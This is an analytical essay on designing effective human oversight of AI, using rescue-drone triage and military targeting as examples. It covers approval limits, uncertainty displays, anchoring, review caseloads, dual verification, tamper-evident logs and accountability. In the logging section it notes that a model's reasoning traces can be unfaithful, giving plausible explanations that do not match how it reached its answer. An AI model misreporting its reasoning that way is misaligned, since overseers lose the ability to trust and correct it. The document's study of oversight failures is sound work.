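Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. A design that leaves the medic unable to prevent a death therefore also gives her a fair excuse for it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough for a given task.

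Their definition would excuse an analyst who never bothered to open a file, because it lacks Devitt's exception for people whose own actions kept them uninformed.

*Don't blame me* (2026) gives some experimental support for linking power and knowledge to responsibility. People who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had a meaningful choice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the other two conditions to the job itself, since stimulating work helps people stay attentive and satisfying work may encourage good intentions. However, designers cannot stop someone who means harm.

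### Fixed limits on what the machine may do

People cannot catch every bad output in time, so designers can rule some out in advance. At the chemical plant, they could let the software raise a casualty's priority on its own, require a medic's approval to lower it, and give the software no way to assign grey or black. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions because they keep a system's activity within limits that people can assess, and because they save human attention for the most important decisions.

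A limit can also depend on how uncertain the software is. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a program proposes a set of answers. Its designers use past cases to make the set large enough to include the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The program decides if a casualty's set contains only yellow, but a medic chooses if it contains both red and yellow. They cite research in which this made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

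The 95% is an average over cases like those the designers used. Even if it holds at the plant, the sets for about 25 of 500 casualties could omit the true category. If the designers used images taken in clear air, smoke could make that number much higher.

*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a Radboud University thesis, compared three ways of instructing a machine partner in a simulated kitchen: single tasks, plays from a prepared playbook, and general goals. Each had strengths and weaknesses, so tighter limits are not always better.

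A limit that requires human approval can fail if the machine makes the estimate that triggers it. Suppose a commander must approve any attack likely to kill more than five bystanders, and the targeting software estimates the deaths. If it wrongly estimates four, the commander won't be asked to approve the attack. Staff under pressure may also loosen a limit, so the system should record who changed it. Designers also need to limit what a system can do after it loses contact with its operator. Longo wants developers to state what a drone swarm will keep doing if that link fails.

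### Displays that show uncertainty

Suppose that a drone hovers over an injured man at the plant who cannot walk. Its camera counts three breaths in five seconds before smoke blocks the view, which is a rate of 36 a minute. One breath more or fewer would change the rate by 12, so the software does not rely on the count alone. It combines the count with the rate it expects in someone who looks lightly injured, 16 a minute, and gives the measurement 40% of the weight:

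displayed rate = 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 16 = 24

Under START, a patient who takes 30 or more breaths a minute is red, or immediate. The software marks the man yellow and shows the medic "24 breaths a minute". She cannot tell that the calculation gave more weight to an assumption about other people than to measurements of his chest. A better display would mark the rate as partly estimated and give a range of 16 to 36. Since that range includes the cut-off of 30, she would know that he might be red.

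Longo recommends marking inferred values and showing conflicting sensor readings separately instead of merging them. If a ground robot's radar measured 38 breaths a minute and another sensor gave a different rate, the medic should see both figures. He also wants displays to show areas that the sensors could not cover. Unsearched ground left blank on a map looks the same as ground where nobody is hurt, whereas shading it gives rescuers a reason to go there.

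Such displays are clearly needed. Longo cites a study in which drones' heart rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and a third of recordings gave no usable reading.

There is less evidence that more information helps people catch errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations and people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes. Marking a value as estimated differs because it points the medic to something she can check, but it needs its own tests. Many of the signs inferred by the Carnegie Mellon system were wrong, so she would have had a lot to check.

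Medics will soon ignore warnings if every figure carries one. The software could display a warning only when a figure's range includes a cut-off, next to a button that sends a robot for another look. Confidence scores also need testing. When the software assigns categories with a confidence score of 80%, about 80% of those casualties should be in the right category, in smoke as well as in clear air.

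### Whose judgment comes first

People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and becomes more likely to consider him dangerous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI. To reduce anchoring, a triage system can have the medic enter a category before it displays its own, then have her reassess the patient if the two differ.

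Green considers this approach promising. According to research that Sterz and colleagues cite, making people think about a case before they decide partly counters anchoring, although people then accept the system less readily.

Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report contrary results. People had six to ten seconds to recognise objects in road traffic with a program's help. When they judged first, 32% of the 3,390 final answers were wrong. When the program marked the objects first and people checked its work, 20% were wrong. People working alone were wrong about 22% of the time. One summary table swaps the rates for the two orders, but the detailed counts and the discussion support the figures given here.

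When people judged first, there were 1,087 wrong answers, and the paper classes 574 of them as incorrect corrections by the AI. More than half of the errors therefore seem to have arisen after the person's own judgment, when the program disagreed. Asking for that judgment first does little good if the person then has no time to check whether the program is right. An analyst with an hour for each file might benefit more from judging first, though this study cannot show that.

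Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's helps an inquiry determine whether they agreed with the machine or deferred to it, even where it does not improve accuracy. A medic in a hurry may enter "yellow" for everyone, without assessing them, to get to the machine's answer. Supervisors can look for first answers that take one second or never vary. An agency could also require an independent judgment only before the gravest decisions, such as classing a living patient as beyond help.

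### Time and caseload

A reviewer with too many cases loses access to knowledge, because she cannot read what is in front of her. In extreme cases she loses causal power too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an override option that disappears within a split second. An agency can calculate a reasonable caseload from the time that a proper review takes:

cases per hour = reviewers × 3,600 / seconds per case

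If a medic needs three minutes to review each casualty, four medics can review 80 an hour. If 120 arrive in an hour, the agency must find two more medics, let the software decide the clearest cases without review, or make 40 people wait. A caseload limit forces managers to make that choice openly. Without a limit, medics have to rush their reviews and are still held responsible for the results.

Nobody should have to wait out a minimum review time before raising a patient's priority or calling off an attack. A bleeding patient, for example, may die while a medic waits for a timer. The minimum makes more sense before lowering a priority or approving an attack that can wait. Extra time also helps only if there is something to examine. An analyst with ten minutes but no access to the underlying file might still miss an error in it.

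*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that analysts give written reasons for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing, because they can sit out a 60-second timer while thinking about something else. According to Green, some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad output stand. Requiring a reason for agreement too means that accepting the output is no longer the easier choice.

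The reasons reviewers give can turn into stock phrases, so the same work also recommends auditing a sample of agreements. If 10% of approved names are wrong and the auditor recognises every error, the probability of finding at least one in a random sample of 50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. If 2% are wrong, the probability is about 64%, so finding no errors is weaker evidence that reviewers are checking properly.

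Time limits don't help an exhausted operator. Some research projects estimate an operator's fatigue from brain activity, heart rate or eye movement, and move tasks to the machine when fatigue seems too high. Shorter shifts avoid three problems that Longo warns about with this approach: the operator may not see why tasks were moved, models based on typical brains can misread neurodivergent people, and employers may later use the data to decide promotions.

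### A second verifier

A second person can catch what the first one missed. The EU's AI Act requires a second check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

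The benefit depends on whether the two people really work separately. Suppose that each verifier would miss 30% of false matches. If they work independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second person copies the first half the time, the figure is:

both miss = 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.20

If the second analyst copies the first's verdict half the time, the second review loses about half its benefit. To prevent copying, an army could hide the first verdict from the second analyst and provide the original images instead of the same summary. A second analyst from outside the first's chain of command would also find it easier to disagree. The review becomes a formality if each analyst signs because they expect the other to check.

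Even when two people check each match, most of the matches they confirm can be wrong if the system is very inaccurate. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. If two verifiers independently checked 100 of its matches and each missed 30% of the false ones, they would both confirm about nine false matches and at most four true ones, so about two-thirds of the confirmed matches would still be wrong.

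### What a log should record

Suppose the medic approves the yellow category for the man in the smoke, and the man dies before anyone reaches him. An investigator then opens the system's log, which could take either of two forms.

| Detail | Log of the approval only | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Yellow, approved by medic 4 at 14:32 | Yellow, approved by medic 4 at 14:32 |
| What the medic could see | Not recorded | "24 breaths a minute", with no sign that the software had partly estimated it |
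| What the system left out of the display | Not recorded | Five seconds of video, with three breaths |
| Time available | Not recorded | Nine seconds, with 21 other cases waiting |
| Alternatives | Not recorded | Approve or override. A manager had switched off repeat checks by robot that morning |
| Reason given | Not recorded | "Breathing normal, no visible bleeding" |

The short log would lead the investigator to medic 4, because hers is the only name in it. He would ask why she gave low priority to a man struggling to breathe, and she would have no record of what she had seen. Longo warns that logs like this can make the operator a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

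With the fuller log, the investigator can question more people. He would ask the interface designers why the screen did not mark the rate as estimated, and the software engineers why the software gave an assumption more weight than the measurement. He would ask the agency's managers to explain who gave one medic 22 cases at once and why one of the managers switched off the repeat checks. He would still interview the medic, but would ask what she could have noticed in nine seconds.

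A fuller log can also raise questions about the operator's decision. If it showed that the screen had marked the rate as estimated, that the medic had two minutes and that a robot was idle beside the man, the investigator would have good reason to ask why she did not send the robot to look again. Longo, drawing on Sie, wants reviews to distinguish overload, culpable violations and reasonable disagreement about the rules, which an investigator cannot do from the short log.

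Investigators also need to know that nobody has rewritten the log. In one common design, software computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one stored in the following entry. The agency could still hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, unless an outside body regularly receives a copy of the latest one. The fingerprints cannot reveal events that the system never recorded.

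For targeting software, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armies to keep readable traces of the model's reasoning. The traces must also be faithful, they add, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Even an accurate log can become a formality if nobody outside the army is allowed to read it. It can also do harm if managers use it to rank reviewers by speed, which would give them a reason to approve names faster.

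### Who answers for what

A log covers what people did, but an investigator also needs to know what each person was supposed to do. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the software to flag old data, while its maker said that it was not responsible for finding such faults. A responsibility table, agreed before use, can prevent this kind of confusion. Longo proposes one with separate duties for engineers, operators, commanders and management, and holds that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. Applied to the plant, it might look like this:

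| Role | Answers for | Needs the authority to |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineer | Showing uncertainty and marking estimates | Delay the release of a misleading display |
| Medic | Checking doubtful cases and overriding errors | Change a category and send a robot back |
| Incident commander | The drones' purpose and the level of acceptable risk | Stop using them |
| Agency management | Staffing, training and caseload | Hire reviewers or suspend the contract |

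The last column is the best test of whether the table matches practice. If the engineer answers for the display but the sales department decides when to release it, the engineer's row is wrong. A table can also go out of date when the software changes or a team shrinks.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. This would give an inquiry somebody to question, even where many people contributed. The named person should be senior enough to slow the pace or reject the software, because naming a junior officer who can do neither would only settle in advance whom to blame.

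### Training

Training can improve access to knowledge by showing people how a system fails. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. A course for triage medics could include examples of wrong breathing rates, two casualties recorded as one, and hidden people in areas that look empty. Analysts could practise on target files that contain old images.

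Green replies that training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it. The bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the machine's output. The nine-country survey experiment also suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people overconfident. If an agency relies on training alone, each medic has to resist a bias that the agency's caseload may strengthen.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that analysts who repeatedly defer to software may become less able to assess a complex case by themselves. Regular exercises without the software would help maintain that ability and show managers whether their staff still have it. A training course that awards a certificate without testing whether people catch wrong outputs mainly protects the agency, which can say after a death that the medic had been warned.

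### Ways to contest an output

A medic who doubts a category needs a way to raise the problem and get a response. Longo calls a system contestable if operators can challenge unreliable inputs, missing features and bias, and if affected people and public bodies can also challenge its purposes and priorities. At the plant, the medic could report that smoke was distorting every breathing rate, and the commander could suspend automatic categories in that area. This does more than an override, which would correct one man's category without fixing the error for other casualties.

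Casualties could also be given a way to ask for a second look, such as a drone with a loudspeaker and microphone that tells them how to do so. A request should not raise anyone's priority, because people who can shout often need help less urgently than those lying still. Families and local groups could challenge the ranking rules after the event, and Longo notes that marginalised people may need intermediaries to help them do this.

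A man on a target list cannot object before an attack, because an army cannot warn him without losing the chance to strike, and his family can complain only after his death. Someone else must therefore raise the objections he would raise. A civilian harm team could do this for each target, provided that it sees the original intelligence and can delay an attack.

Green criticises rights to human review that apply only after the harm, because they leave it to victims to seek review, and victims may not know that a machine was involved. Longo describes a similar problem, the "transparency fallacy", in which people receive an explanation but no reviewer or remedy. An agency can check whether its review procedure has become a formality by counting the challenges that changed a category, a rule or the software, and measuring how long the changes took.

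### Barriers to repurposing

Software that finds injured people also maps where people are. An army could use that map to attack wounded enemies, whom humanitarian law protects, or the soldiers who come to help them. Longo wrote his study for a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders, so the risk is realistic. He asks developers whether the same software is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how they keep the two apart.

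In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) use the term "intention creep" for gradual changes in a system's function, such as when operators experimenting with Project Maven's video analysis turned it towards targeting. They argue that a system may need a fresh legal review when its function changes, even if the code does not. For a rescue system, a new data connection or a new label for people could trigger this review.

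Technical barriers can make it harder to turn a casualty finder into a tool for surveillance or targeting. Engineers can leave out any connection to weapon systems, encrypt casualties' positions with keys that only the rescue agency holds, and delete the positions after the operation. They can also refuse to add a category such as "adversary". Longo supports "ethical hard stops", built-in limits that a system must not cross, to keep this change from happening quietly.

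None of this would stop a determined army with a copy of the software, because a program that recognises people lying down will also recognise soldiers lying down. Barriers work best against gradual drift into new uses, since someone has to remove them deliberately and leaves a record. They are weakest when the organisation that wants the new use can also remove them.

### Green's objection

Green's objection applies to all of these measures. He reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that many permit a risky system if a person oversees it. Most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly, following wrong advice and often overriding correct advice. Requiring oversight therefore does little to prevent harm, but it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. It also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit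 police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the officers who had used it.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but point to cases in which people did catch a machine's errors. They argue against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. In their view, the overseer in many of the failures Green describes lacked knowledge, self-control or real power, and better design could supply some of these.

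Green anticipates part of this reply. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This is a serious problem for a clerk who has only the software's data, but less so for a medic beside the casualty, who can feel a pulse that the drone could not measure. Oversight is therefore easier to defend when the person has information that the machine lacks than when an analyst looks at a summary of the machine's own data.

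He also argues that even perfect oversight would make an unjust system look acceptable. This matters more for targeting than for rescue, since few people object to finding casualties but many object to ranking people for attack. A well-designed review screen could help an army avoid asking whether it should compile such lists at all.

Green would keep people in these decisions. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify its use in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. The evidence would come from experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring how people use the system once it is adopted. The algorithm's role should be smaller when a decision needs more discretion or the algorithm is less trustworthy. By that standard, software might map the plant by itself but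 should have little influence on who is judged beyond help.

Every measure in this section could go through such tests, so his proposal is compatible with the four conditions. A rescue agency could count how many wrong breathing rates its medics catch with and without marked estimates, and publish the result before buying the system. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that clear standards for "effective" oversight are still missing, so an agency could choose a test it knows it will pass. Public approval is also harder for an army, which would have to reveal to its enemies how it selects targets. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could examine the tests in private, but the people the system might select would have no vote in it.
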